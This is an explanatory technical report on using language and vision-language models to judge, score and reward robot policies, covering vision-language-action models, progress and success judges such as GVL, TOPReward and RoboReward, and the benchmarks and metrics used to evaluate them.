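# Language and Vision-Language Models as Judges of Robots: Scoring, Rewarding and Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models

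## Robot policies, rewards and why a model is asked to judge

A robot policy is the rule, today usually a neural network, that picks a robot's next action from its sensor readings. Engineers long built a separate policy for each job. Since 2023, laboratories have also trained general policies, which take an instruction in ordinary language, such as "put the carrot in the bowl", and attempt to carry it out. Measuring or improving such a policy requires knowing whether each attempt succeeded. A person can watch and decide, but increasingly a language model or a vision-language model does this from a video of the attempt. In this report, an execution is one complete attempt (also called a rollout or episode), and a judge is a model that assesses executions against an instruction.

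### How a vision-language-action model works

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy, built on a VLM, that turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) dates the breakthrough to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a multimodal language model that generates robot actions directly. RT-2 stayed closed to outsiders, but *OpenVLA* (2024) describes an open model of the same kind with 7 billion parameters. Many later systems used OpenVLA as their backbone, according to *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025).

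At each step, OpenVLA receives one 224-by-224-pixel camera image and the instruction. The image goes through two vision encoders in parallel, which are networks that turn small patches of an image into lists of numbers. One, SigLIP, was trained to match images to captions, so its features represent what things are. The other, DINOv2, was trained on images without text and captures finer spatial detail. OpenVLA joins the two sets of features patch by patch, and a small network called the projector maps the result into the numerical space that the language model uses for words. The language model, Llama 2, then processes the patches and the instruction as one sequence and continues it.

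The continuation encodes seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it. A language model can emit only tokens, the entries of a fixed vocabulary, so the designers had to write motor commands as tokens. For each of the seven dimensions, they divided the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data into 256 equal bins. Leaving out the extremes keeps a few unusually large movements from widening every bin. If sideways movements in the data ran from −2 to +2 centimetres per step, a bin would cover about 0.16 millimetres. The designers then overwrote the 256 least-used tokens in Llama's vocabulary, one for each bin number.

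OpenVLA learned by imitation, which is also called supervised fine-tuning in work on VLAs. Its training data was 970,000 demonstrations by single-arm robots, selected from Open X-Embodiment, a community pool of more than 70 robot datasets. For every recorded moment, the network receives the image and the instruction and predicts the tokens of the action the demonstrator took. The loss is the usual one for language models, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct token, computed over action tokens only. The final run made 27 passes through the data and took 14 days on 64 GPUs. OpenVLA's success rate across 29 tasks was 16.5 percentage points higher than that of RT-2-X, a closed model with 55 billion parameters. But it used a single image with no memory of earlier ones, produced only about six actions per second on a consumer GPU, and typically had success rates below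 90 percent.

Most later work changed how these models output actions. OpenVLA generates its seven action tokens one after another, which takes a third of a second on a data-centre GPU. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) modified the model to generate them all in one pass, predict a chunk of several future steps at once, and output continuous values instead of bins. Kim, Finn and Liang tested this version, OpenVLA-OFT, on *LIBERO* (2023), a simulated manipulation benchmark whose four standard suites of ten tasks vary the layout, the objects, the goals and the length of the task. Average success rose from 76.5 to 97.1 percent, and action generation became 26 times faster.

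*π0* (2024), from the company Physical Intelligence, generates continuous actions another way. It pairs a VLM backbone with an "action expert" that uses flow matching, which starts from random numbers and moves them, in a few steps, towards a plausible sequence of actions. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models*, see the field moving from discrete tokens to this kind of continuous generation. Backbones have meanwhile shrunk, and *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) puts most of them between 2 and 4 billion parameters.

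By April 2026, Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) could follow new commands and perform tasks absent from its training data, including folding laundry with a robot for which no laundry data existed. In October, the company opened its latest models to outside developers for fine-tuning. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes how its early partners, in fields from heavy machinery to kitchens, work with the models. They collect demonstrations, train, test on the robot, and use the failures to choose what to record next. To do this, someone has to be able to tell the failures from the successes.

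### What imitation leaves uncorrected

Imitation learning trains a policy on situations the demonstrator encountered. A policy that drifts a centimetre off course receives an image unlike any in its training data, so its next action is probably worse, and the one after that worse again. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a worst-case bound on these compounding errors. If the policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in situations the demonstrator would encounter, it can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes in expectation over $T$ steps of acting on its own, compared with $T\epsilon$ if errors did not compound. With one error in 10,000 steps and a task of 100 steps, that is 1 expected mistake rather than 0.01. Some problems reach the bound, but a task that tolerates small errors will stay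 well below it.

More demonstrations help only up to a point. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenVLA on a simulated pick-and-place task with up to 64,000 demonstrations and found that performance leveled off at roughly 16,000. When a grasp failed, the policy trained by imitation continued the motion as if it held the object, whereas a version trained by reinforcement learning had learned to recover. The comparison somewhat disadvantages imitation because a motion planner generated the demonstrations, which probably contain no failed grasps to learn from. People who steer a robot fumble and try again, so their demonstrations do include recoveries.

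One remedy that still relies on imitation is the DAgger algorithm of Ross and colleagues. The policy acts, an expert supplies the right action for each situation the policy reached, and those pairs join the training data. Under suitable conditions, mistakes then grow only in proportion to $T$, but the method needs an expert on call. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, have human operators take over a real robot when it goes wrong. They consider these corrections useful against large mistakes but unlikely to fix everything. Taking over disrupts the execution, operators differ in quality, and they cannot make a policy subtly faster by correcting it. And a policy trained only by imitation can at best match its demonstrators.

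### Rewards, and where they used to come from

Reinforcement learning replaces the example with a number. At step $t$ the policy $\pi$ receives an observation and the instruction, chooses an action, and earns a reward $r_t$. The rewards of one execution $\tau$ add up to its return, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right]$$

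The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the executions that the policy produces. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less; at $\gamma = 1$, all rewards count equally. Many algorithms also estimate a value, which is the return expected from a given moment onward, and an advantage, which is how much better an action does than that expectation. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. The formula doesn't use demonstrations, so a policy can learn from its own failed grasps and can in principle outperform the people who taught it, provided that $r_t$ measures the right thing.

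A sparse reward is given once, at the end of the execution. Amin and colleagues derive theirs from a single label, success or failure. Each step before the last receives a reward of −1, and the last step receives 0 if the execution succeeded or a large negative reward if it failed. A success after 200 steps returns −200 and one after 300 steps returns −300, so faster successes get a higher return even though the label doesn't record speed. With this reward and human corrections, their π∗0.6 model more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour when making espresso and folding varied laundry.

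A dense reward gives information at every step, such as how much closer the carrot has come to the bowl, so the policy can learn which part of a long execution helped. Because it scores every step, it also has to be right far more often than a sparse reward.

For decades, these numbers usually came from hand-written rules. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical form as a distance to the target plus a success condition, such as the bowl resting on the plate with the gripper open. This is easy to define for a carrot and a bowl, but for a button-up shirt it is much less clear what to measure the distance to. Researchers have prompted language models to write such reward code, which reduces manual coding, but each task still needs its own code, and the code still needs measurements as input.

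In simulation the measurements are easy to get, because the simulator stores the position of every object. Liu and colleagues gave their policy a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the correct object and 1.0 for placing it. Reward computed from simulator state is about as reliable as reward gets, and together with the reports of human observers it serves as the ground truth for checking judges. Easy measurement also makes simulated test suites popular. LIBERO is one, and another is SIMPLER, which reproduces real robot set-ups in simulation so that researchers can test policies trained on real-world data without the robot. But somebody has to build every scene and write every success condition, and in a physical kitchen there is no stored record of where the objects are.

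Human labellers can judge any task, including laundry, and Amin and colleagues had raters assess each evaluated execution on several measures of quality. The obstacle is labour, since a thousand attempts at folding a T-shirt can fill 55 hours of video under the study's 200-second limit. Labellers who look only at the final frame finish faster but miss anything that went wrong earlier. The policy also changes as it trains, so each round of practice produces new executions to label.

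Any of these sources is practical for a single task. For a general policy, the work grows with the number of instructions, because each new one needs another rule, another simulated scene or more hours of watching the robot.

### A model in the judge's place

With a judge, that work is shared across all tasks. Liang and colleagues, whose late-2026 survey counts 114 methods of this general kind, write the judge as a function $\hat{y}=F(g,e)$, where $g$ is the task description and $e$ the evidence, usually video. A new task requires changing only the text in $g$. As with VLAs, the reason to expect this to work is that a VLM has already learned from internet data what carrots and bowls look like and what "in" means. When a policy trains to increase the judge's output, the judge is a reward model. *RoboReward* (2026), which presents two such models, still describes reward modelling as a key bottleneck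 for reinforcement learning in the real world, so using a judge removes some of the difficulty but moves some of it to building the reward model.

The answer takes one of three basic forms. Suppose the robot lifts the carrot, carries it across the table and drops it just outside the bowl.

- **A verdict** is a yes or no on success, here a no. It settles what the user most wants to know, but it gives the near miss the same mark as an execution in which the arm never moved.
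- **A progress score** estimates how far the task has advanced, usually from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 5. This execution might earn 0.7. The change in score from one moment to the next can serve as a dense reward.
- **A preference** picks the better of two executions, states or actions. Against an attempt in which the gripper never touched the carrot, this one wins.

Many judges learn a scale of task progress from demonstrations, on the assumption that later frames show more progress. This assumption holds for successful demonstrations but fails when a robot stalls or drops an object it has picked up.

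Preferences avoid the problem of scale at the cost of saying less. Models that learn from them commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives each execution a utility $u$ and sets the probability that the first beats the second at

$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_1-u_2)}}$$

Only the difference matters. Adding 5 to every utility changes no prediction, so a utility on its own cannot show whether either execution succeeded.

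The forms can be partly converted into one another (a progress score above a threshold becomes a verdict), and some judges return several at once. Liang and colleagues also treat time estimates, such as the seconds left until completion, as a separate category. The accuracy needed depends on the use. To choose between two candidate actions, the judge only has to rank them correctly. Training a policy on the score requires much more accuracy, because training pushes the policy toward whatever scores well, including behavior the judge scores too high by mistake.

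### Counting a judge's mistakes

The table below shows ten invented robot attempts at "put the carrot in the bowl", in a scene that also contains a potato. A person who was present supplied the ground truth.

| No. | What the robot did | Ground truth | Judge's verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Put the carrot in the bowl | success | success | correct |
| 2 | Put the carrot in the bowl on a second try | success | success | correct |
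| 3 | Put the carrot in the bowl, with its arm blocking the camera | success | failure | false negative |
| 4 | Put the potato in the bowl | failure | success | false positive |
| 5 | Left the carrot leaning against the outside of the bowl | failure | success | false positive |
| 6 | Dropped the carrot halfway | failure | failure | correct |
| 7 | Closed its gripper beside the carrot | failure | failure | correct |
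| 8 | Lifted the carrot and never let go | failure | failure | correct |
| 9 | Knocked the bowl over | failure | failure | correct |
| 10 | Did not reach the table | failure | failure | correct |

A false positive is a failed execution that the judge marks as a success, and a false negative is a successful execution that it marks as a failure. Execution 4 is also a wrong-object failure, meaning the robot performed the right action on an object other than the one named.

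Seven of the ten verdicts are correct, which makes an accuracy of 70 percent. A useless judge that answered "failure" every time would score 70 percent too, simply because seven of the executions failed. Balanced accuracy takes that advantage away by averaging the share of successes that the judge recognises with the share of failures that it recognises:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2}{3}+\frac{5}{7}\right)\approx 0.69$$

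The judge that always answers "failure" recognises no successes and all failures, and so comes out at 0.50, no better than tossing a coin.

Balanced accuracy accounts for both kinds of mistake, but their consequences differ. Someone who used this judge to measure the policy would report four successes instead of three, because the false negative partly offsets the two false positives. In training, a false negative withholds reward from a good execution and slows learning, while a false positive rewards a failure. Two of the four executions this judge would reward are failures, so a policy trained on its verdicts may learn to produce more failures. This is how reward hacking begins, with the policy gaining reward through the judge's errors instead of by doing the task.

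## Scoring robot videos with general-purpose models

How often a judge makes these mistakes depends on the model and on how engineers get a score out of it. Liang and colleagues questioned the same Gemini model about the same robot videos in three ways and got three clearly different accuracies. A general-purpose vision-language model has no output for task success or progress, so each method must build a score from something the model does compute: a similarity, an answer, a written number or the probability of a single word.

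### Comparing an image with a sentence

The earliest method uses CLIP (2021) to measure how well an image matches a sentence, without asking the model a question. CLIP is a pair of networks trained on captioned images. One turns an image into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and the other turns a sentence into an embedding of the same length. Training made the embeddings of matching images and captions point in similar directions, and those of mismatched pairs point in different directions. The embedding of an image of a carrot in a bowl should therefore be close to that of the sentence "a carrot in a bowl".

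Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used this closeness as a reward. After each step, the simulator renders an image $s$, CLIP embeds it, and the policy receives the cosine of the angle between the image embedding $E_I(s)$ and the embedding $E_L(l)$ of a goal sentence $l$:

$$R(s)=\frac{E_L(l)\cdot E_I(s)}{\lVert E_L(l)\rVert\,\lVert E_I(s)\rVert}$$

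The result lies between −1 and 1. It is a dense reward because it is computed at every step. "Zero-shot" in the title means that nobody has to collect examples of the task.

Much of an image embedding has nothing to do with the goal. It may encode the colour of the floor, for instance. To filter this out, Rocamonde and colleagues add a second sentence that describes the scene in its neutral state. For the goal "a humanoid robot kneeling", the baseline is "a humanoid robot". Let $\mathbf{g}$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{s}$ be the embeddings of the goal, the baseline and the image, each scaled to length 1, and let $\mathrm{proj}_L\,\mathbf{s}$ be the point closest to $\mathbf{s}$ on the line through $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{g}$. The corrected reward is

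$$R_{\text{reg}}(s)=1-\tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert \alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L\,\mathbf{s}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{s}-\mathbf{g}\right\rVert^2$$

At $\alpha=0$, the score is the plain cosine. At $\alpha=1$, it depends only on the image's position along the line from baseline to goal. If the two sentences have a cosine of 0.8, an image that projects onto the baseline scores 0.8 and one that projects onto the goal scores 1. The line may miss something relevant, so $\alpha$ stays adjustable. Most values between 0 and 1 worked better than either extreme.

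In the main test, CLIP supplied the only reward for a simulated humanoid, with one sentence per task. One rater watched 100 executions of each task and counted each as a success if the humanoid held the pose at least half the time. Even without the baseline correction, the policies reached 100 percent on five of eight tasks, including kneeling and doing the splits. "Hands on hips" reached 64 percent, and "arms crossed" and "standing on one leg" reached 0. Standing on one leg may be impossible for this humanoid, which has round feet. The two arm poses look much like ordinary standing, and CLIP probably can't tell the difference.

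Success depended heavily on the simulation's appearance, and also on the size of the CLIP model. With the simulator's standard colours, the robot knelt successfully in 36 percent of attempts. More realistic textures raised this to 91 percent, and a better camera position raised it to 100 percent. Training with any of three smaller CLIP models produced no successful kneeling, while the largest model produced a 100 percent success rate. The reward's agreement with human labels improved smoothly with model size, so it was little help in predicting how large a model training would need to succeed.

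Image-text similarity did worse on videos of robot manipulation. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) tested LIV, a CLIP-style model fine-tuned on human videos, on robot demonstrations with written goals. LIV's scores put the frames in essentially random order. Liang and colleagues count image-text similarity among the field's early methods, and recent judges more often learn from robot data. A later variant, *Reward-Zero* (2026), has a VLM describe the scene in words, then compares the description's embedding with the goal's.

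### Asking whether the robot succeeded

A VLM that answers in text can judge a video more directly. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) put the instruction into a fixed question, such as "Did the robot successfully insert a medium gear?", and had the model answer yes or no. They call this format SuccessVQA, after visual question answering. The input is a clip of eight frames, one per second. For a task that ends in a visible state, such as a gear on its peg, an execution counts as a success if the answer is "no" for the first clip and "yes" for the last. The first condition excludes cases where the gear was already in place.

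Du and colleagues used Flamingo, a DeepMind VLM with 3 billion parameters. Its answers were close to chance until they fine-tuned its vision layers on clips that people had labelled, so the method began with a trained judge. They compared it with detectors that engineers had built for each setting.

One set of tests used a simulated house and varied the language of the instructions, which people had typed. On tasks from the training data, including rephrased versions, the fine-tuned Flamingo reached a balanced accuracy of 83 to 85 percent. People reach only about 88 percent because they don't always agree with one another. On new tasks with unfamiliar objects or verbs, such as hitting a candle with a pillow, Flamingo's accuracy fell to 59 percent and the purpose-built detector's fell to 50 percent.

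Other tests changed the scene around a real arm that inserted and removed gears. When the recordings came from a camera on the other side of the basket, Flamingo lost 4 to 8 points of balanced accuracy, depending on the task, and the purpose-built detectors lost 11 to 48. Adding two pegs and a board as distractions lowered Flamingo's score by at most 4.5 points and the purpose-built detectors' scores by up to 27. But in the familiar scene, the purpose-built detectors were better on all six tasks, scoring 97 to 99 percent compared with Flamingo's 82 to 96. Pretraining on internet data made Flamingo more robust to changes in the scene, but not more accurate in the familiar one.

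*Vision-Language Models for Robot Success Detection* (Luo, 2024) tested how well a VLM fine-tuned to judge success on one robot dataset could judge it on another. It used MiniGPT-4, an open VLM, with single images as input. After fine-tuning on 400 executions from Bridge, a Berkeley dataset covering 24 environments, the model had a balanced accuracy of only 52 percent on a cloth-sweeping task that another Berkeley laboratory had recorded with a different robot. It answered "no" to almost everything and missed 94 percent of the successes. Fine-tuning on 25 executions of the cloth task instead gave a balanced accuracy of 95 percent, and adding the Bridge data to those 25 lowered it to 90 percent.

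Rewording the question lowered this judge's score by 1 point, while altering the images with rotation, blur, noise or similar changes lowered it by 20. Flamingo's score fell less with a new camera, perhaps because Du and colleagues had more than 100,000 gear demonstrations to train on. Luo's high scores also come from a fairly easy task. The "successes" were the last three images of each demonstration and the "failures" were earlier images from the same demonstrations, so the judge had to distinguish finished tasks from unfinished ones, but not from botched ones.

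In 2024, Ma and colleagues tested whether a stronger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, could judge success without fine-tuning, giving it whole videos of six simulated two-armed tasks. It recognised 73 percent of the successes, but its precision, the share of its "success" verdicts that were correct, was only 33 percent. (These figures are presumably averages over tasks, because the policy succeeded about half the time, and recognising 73 percent of the successes in the pooled executions would keep precision above 42 percent.) Asking the model to reason in writing before it answered raised precision to 44 percent. Training a policy on the executions that passed this filter often made performance worse, probably because so many failures had passed as well.

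### Estimating progress from shuffled frames

The obvious way to get a progress score is to show the model the frames in order and ask for a completion percentage for each. When Ma and colleagues did this, Gemini gave percentages that rose in a nearly straight line, whatever the robot had done. They suspect that the order acts as a cue, since VLMs are trained on videos whose frames are in order. Steadily rising percentages are also roughly right for any successful demonstration, so the model can produce them without using the content of the frames.

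Their method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), removes the cue by shuffling:

1. A program picks 30 evenly spaced frames from the video and puts them in random order.
2. The VLM receives the instruction, the true first frame marked as the start, and the shuffled frames.
3. It writes a whole number from 0 to 100 for each frame in turn, with its earlier answers still in view.
4. The program puts the numbers back in chronological order, which gives a progress curve.

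The first frame has to stay fixed because many videos make equal sense backwards. Frames of a drawer opening, for example, could also come from a drawer closing. Scoring all the frames in one query also matters, because when Gemini scored each frame separately, its scores for a set of demonstrations were unrelated to the order of the frames.

To check the curves without human labels, Ma and colleagues introduced value-order correlation (VOC), the rank correlation between the model's estimates and the order in which the frames occurred. For $n$ frames without ties, it equals

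$$\text{VOC}=1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n}d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between frame $i$'s place in time and the rank of its estimate. It runs from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (exactly in order). The table shows two invented executions of "put the carrot in the bowl", with five frames each. In the second, the robot drops the carrot.

| Frame | Successful execution | Estimate | Rank | Failed execution | Estimate | Rank |
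|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carrot on the table | 0 | 1 | Carrot on the table | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Gripper around the carrot | 20 | 2 | Gripper around the carrot | 30 | 4 |
| 3 | Carrot in the air | 60 | 4 | Carrot in the air | 60 | 5 |
| 4 | Carrot above the bowl | 45 | 3 | Carrot back on the table | 20 | 3 |
| 5 | Carrot in the bowl | 100 | 5 | Gripper moving away | 10 | 2 |

In the successful execution, the model swapped frames 3 and 4. The squared differences add up to 2, so VOC is $1-12/120=0.9$. In the failed one, they add up to 18, so VOC is 0.1. A low VOC can therefore flag a failure, and Ma and colleagues built a success detector that accepts executions with a VOC above 0.5. On the six simulated tasks, its precision was 0.71, about twice that of the direct question. The detector didn't work without shuffling, because failed executions got high values too.

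VOC uses only the ranks of the estimates. If the estimates for the successful execution had been 0, 1, 3, 2 and 4 percent, VOC would still be 0.9, although a final estimate of 4 percent would mean that the robot had barely started. A score that only counts elapsed seconds gets a perfect VOC of 1. The metric also makes little sense for tasks like wiping or stirring, where the same positions recur.

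Across the Open X-Embodiment pool, average VOC ranged from 0.74 for RT-1, a set of human-steered demonstrations, to −0.85 for RoboNet, which contains largely undirected motion. DROID, a large household dataset, averaged −0.01, and the low-scoring videos often had poor camera angles or a hidden gripper. Ma and colleagues interpret these differences as a measure of data quality, but they also use VOC to evaluate the judge. When VOC is low, someone still has to watch the videos to find out whether the data or the judge is at fault.

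GVL had more trouble with long two-armed tasks such as folding a dress, where its median VOC was 0.12. Adding one solved example to the prompt, with shuffled frames and correct percentages, raised the median to 0.37. The example could show a person doing the task instead of a robot.

The method also needs a strong model. *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) ran GVL on 33 Open X-Embodiment datasets and got an average VOC of 0.57 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 0.22 with Qwen3-VL-8B and about zero with Molmo2-8B, both open models. *OpenGVL* (2025) turned the shuffled-frame task into a public benchmark for VLMs, though with a single prompt and only expert demonstrations. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) plots two example executions in which GVL's estimates, even with GPT-5, fluctuated much more than those of trained judges.

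Shuffling the frames may no longer be useful with current models. Liang and colleagues ran GVL on Gemini 3.8 Flash and compared its final score for each execution with how much of the task the robot had completed. The rank agreement was 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same model reached 0.60 when it received the frames in their natural order. The prompts also differed in other ways, so this doesn't isolate the effect of shuffling, but the shortcut that made shuffling necessary in 2024 seems to have weakened.

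### Reading the probability of one word

Chen and colleagues suspected that open models understand the videos better than their GVL results suggest and mainly have trouble writing consistent numbers. Their method, TOPReward, needs no written output. Before a language model emits a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. TOPReward gives the model the video up to time $t$, followed by a statement that the video shows a robot completing the instruction, and asks whether the statement is true. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the next token is "True":

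$$r_t=\log p(\text{True}\mid \text{video up to } t,\ \text{instruction})$$

The score is 0 if the model is certain of "True" and falls towards minus infinity as "True" becomes less likely. Repeating the query for longer and longer pieces of the video gives a curve of the score over time. Because each score uses only the past, the method can run while the robot is still moving.

Log-probabilities are awkward to read, so for display and for computing VOC, Chen and colleagues rescale each execution:

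$$s_t=\frac{r_t-\min_j r_j}{\max_j r_j-\min_j r_j+\varepsilon}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The rescaling needs the complete execution, and it stretches almost every curve to run from 0 to 1, so even an attempt in which the arm hardly moved will score near 1 at some point. To compare executions, an engineer has to use the raw values.

Chen and colleagues chose the word "True" because its probability differed most between successful and failed executions, so a method that otherwise needs no labelled data used some to pick the word. They also tried scoring the probability of the whole instruction, which worked less well. If the instruction is to peel an apple, any video showing an apple probably makes the word "apple" likely, whether or not the apple gets peeled.

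For testing, the team built ManiRewardBench, which has 130 real tasks on four robot platforms, from folding a towel to pressing keys in order. The progress test uses 497 successful executions of 113 of these tasks. The table gives average VOC on this test and on the 33 Open X-Embodiment datasets. Robometer, in the last row, is a judge trained on robot data.

| Method | Model | Open X-Embodiment | ManiRewardBench |
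|---|---|---|---|
| GVL | Molmo2-8B | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| GVL | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| GVL | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.57 | – |
| TOPReward | Molmo2-8B | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| TOPReward | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| TOPReward | Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| TOPReward | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.43 | – |
| Robometer | 4B | 0.84 | 0.86 |

With the same Qwen model, reading a probability orders frames far better than asking for numbers. With Gemini, asking for numbers works better, probably because of formatting. Google's interface wraps every prompt in a chat template, the markup that separates a user's message from the model's reply. When Chen and colleagues added such a template to their prompt for Qwen3-VL-8B, its average VOC on three of the platforms fell from 0.95 to 0.50. Because prompt formatting alone can change the result this much, anyone who adopts the method has to check the prompt again for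 each model.

VOC can't show whether a score depends on the instruction, so Chen and colleagues also paired successful videos with instructions from other tasks. The average score fell from −1.68 to −5.04, or from a probability of roughly 19 percent to 0.6 percent, which shows that the instruction clearly affects the score. But the probability can't be taken as the chance of success, since it was only 19 percent for correct videos. Instructions from other tasks also usually describe quite different actions, so these mismatches are easier to detect than a robot picking up a potato instead of the carrot.

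In a test on 150 successful and 129 failed executions, a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 94 percent of the time with Qwen3-VL-8B and 97 percent with the 32B version. The figure was 93 percent for Robometer and 73 percent for GVL. The score here was more elaborate. It combined the rise in "True" relative to "False" over the execution with a separate yes-or-no question about the full video, and both parts were standardised across all the test videos. Scoring a single new execution this way would therefore require a batch of others for comparison.

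TOPReward did much worse when Liang and colleagues tested it on recordings of learned policies, which included failures and partial successes. Its final scores identified the most complete execution of a task less often than random choice would. The simpler score may explain part of the gap, as may the change from clean demonstrations to messy attempts. *D&A* (2026) reports that both GVL and TOPReward lean towards success, and attributes this to a form of confirmation bias in which the model reports progress that never happened. TOPReward's prompt does open by stating that the robot completes the task. *D&A* (short for "describe and assess") instead has the VLM describe the video first and judge progress in a second stage. This method needs no robot data either, and on reward benchmarks it matched or beat judges trained on such data.

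Scores from models that haven't been fine-tuned as judges can improve a policy, but not reliably. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the π0 model on six real tasks, giving more weight to the steps of a demonstration at which $r_t$ rose. The resulting policy beat ordinary imitation on all six, with ten trials per task. *Large Reward Models* (2026) describes a similar experiment on four tasks, with progress scores from a Qwen3-VL that had not been fine-tuned and 60 trials per task. Success at pulling a tissue from its box rose from 8 to 95 percent, but success at opening a drawer fell from 47 to 18 percent, and success also fell on one of the other two tasks. Scores from a VLM fine-tuned as a judge improved the policy on all four.

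### Having a language model write the reward

A language model can also produce rewards by writing the code that computes them, without watching the robot. In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (2023), one prompt turns the instruction into a description of the motion, and a second turns that description into calls to reward functions that engineers wrote in advance. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) lets GPT-4 write the code freely. On 13 of 17 simulated manipulation tasks, policies trained with its rewards did about as well as or better than policies trained with expert-written ones. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) adds a search over reward programs. GPT-4 receives the simulator's source code and writes 16 programs, a policy trains on each one that runs, and the best program goes back to GPT-4 for revision with training statistics. After five rounds,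 its rewards beat those of human experts on 83 percent of 29 tasks.

Like hand-written rewards, all of this code processes no images, so it reads measurements such as object positions from the simulator's state. Eureka's search also needs a ground-truth measure of success to decide which program is best. When Xie and colleagues moved two finished policies to a real arm, they had to add an image-segmentation model and a depth camera to estimate where the objects were. Later systems combine the two approaches. CoRe, one of the methods in Liang and colleagues' survey, starts from a reward written as code and adds a correction learned from a VLM's preferences.

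## Training a judge on robot data

Fine-tuning a VLM on robot videos with known outcomes should make it a better judge than prompting alone, but almost all the available videos show successes. Laboratories recorded most of them for imitation learning, which needs behaviour worth copying. Every execution that *RoboReward* took from Open X-Embodiment, for example, was a successful demonstration.

A judge trained only on successful demonstrations can minimise its loss by always answering "success", or by increasing its progress score over time, whatever the robot does. Recording failures on purpose takes operators' time, and someone would have to label the progress at each moment of a failed grasp. Several teams have therefore made artificial failures from successful recordings by changing the instruction, cutting the video short, playing part of it backwards or editing the images.

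### Relabelled and clipped videos: RoboReward

RoboReward takes an instruction and a whole video and outputs one score for the state at the end:

- **1:** Nothing relevant to the goal has changed, for instance because the robot handled a different object.
- **2:** There is a small change towards the goal, but not enough.
- **3:** There is good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are unmet.
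- **4:** Only one minor requirement is unmet.
- **5:** The final state meets every requirement.

The team chose this scale after an experiment on three simulated tasks. They fine-tuned a VLM to predict success, a continuous progress score or a five-level one, and trained policies on each type of prediction. Policies learned much faster from either progress score than from success predictions, and nearly as fast as from ground-truth reward. The five-level score worked about as well as the continuous one, and people can apply it more consistently. In the same simulations, judges with smaller errors on held-out executions tended to produce better policies (correlation 0.83).

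To get examples of low scores, the team kept the video and changed the instruction. Suppose a robot puts a pepper in a pot on the stove. If the instruction had been to put the pepper on a shelf, the same video would show partial progress, because the robot did move the pepper. If it had been to clean the pot, the video would show none. Language models write these instructions in four steps:

1. GPT-5 mini describes the scene, the robot's actions and the final state.
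2. It then plans a different way of falling short for each score from 1 to 4.
3. Qwen3-4B, a small text model, writes one command per score.
4. GPT-5 mini checks the commands and scores against the video and rejects inconsistent sets.

The team also clipped successful videos at early, middle and late points while keeping the original instruction. Real failures came from RoboArena, a collection of policy trials that people had scored from 0 to 100. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-VL models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on a total of 45,072 examples.

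The test set, RoboRewardBench, contains 2,831 executions of tasks that do not appear in the training data. The metric is mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and the correct score. Of 22 models, RoboReward 8B had the lowest error, 0.665, followed by GPT-5 mini at 0.691 and GPT-5 at 0.811. The Qwen model that RoboReward 8B started from had an error of 0.892, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics, had 0.906. RoboReward's error ranged from 0.10 on a pick-and-place dataset to 1.39 on one in which two arms handle a towel.

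Two features of the benchmark make the ranking less certain. First, GPT-5 mini helped create and check the labels, and the people who verified them saw its reasoning, which may help explain why it beat the larger GPT-5. Second, the overall figure weights its 23 data sources equally, so the 1,000 RoboArena executions count for less than a twentieth of it. On those executions, which include real failures, fine-tuning lowered the 8B model's error only from 0.847 to 0.768.

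The team also retrained the 4B model without some of the artificial examples:

| Training data for the 4B model | Error, whole benchmark | Error, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-VL 4B as released) | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| Demonstrations and RoboArena | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| The same plus relabelled instructions | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| The same plus relabelled instructions and clipped videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |

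Fine-tuning without artificial negatives made the model worse than it was before. It had presumably learned to give a 5 to any footage that looks like a demonstration. The real failures in RoboArena did not prevent this, probably because they all come from one type of robot.

On RoboArena, however, the artificial negatives made almost no difference. In the rest of the benchmark, the low-scoring examples are artificial too, made by relabelling or clipping successes. The ablation therefore shows that training on artificial negatives helps a judge recognise other artificial negatives, but not that it helps with the failures of a real policy.

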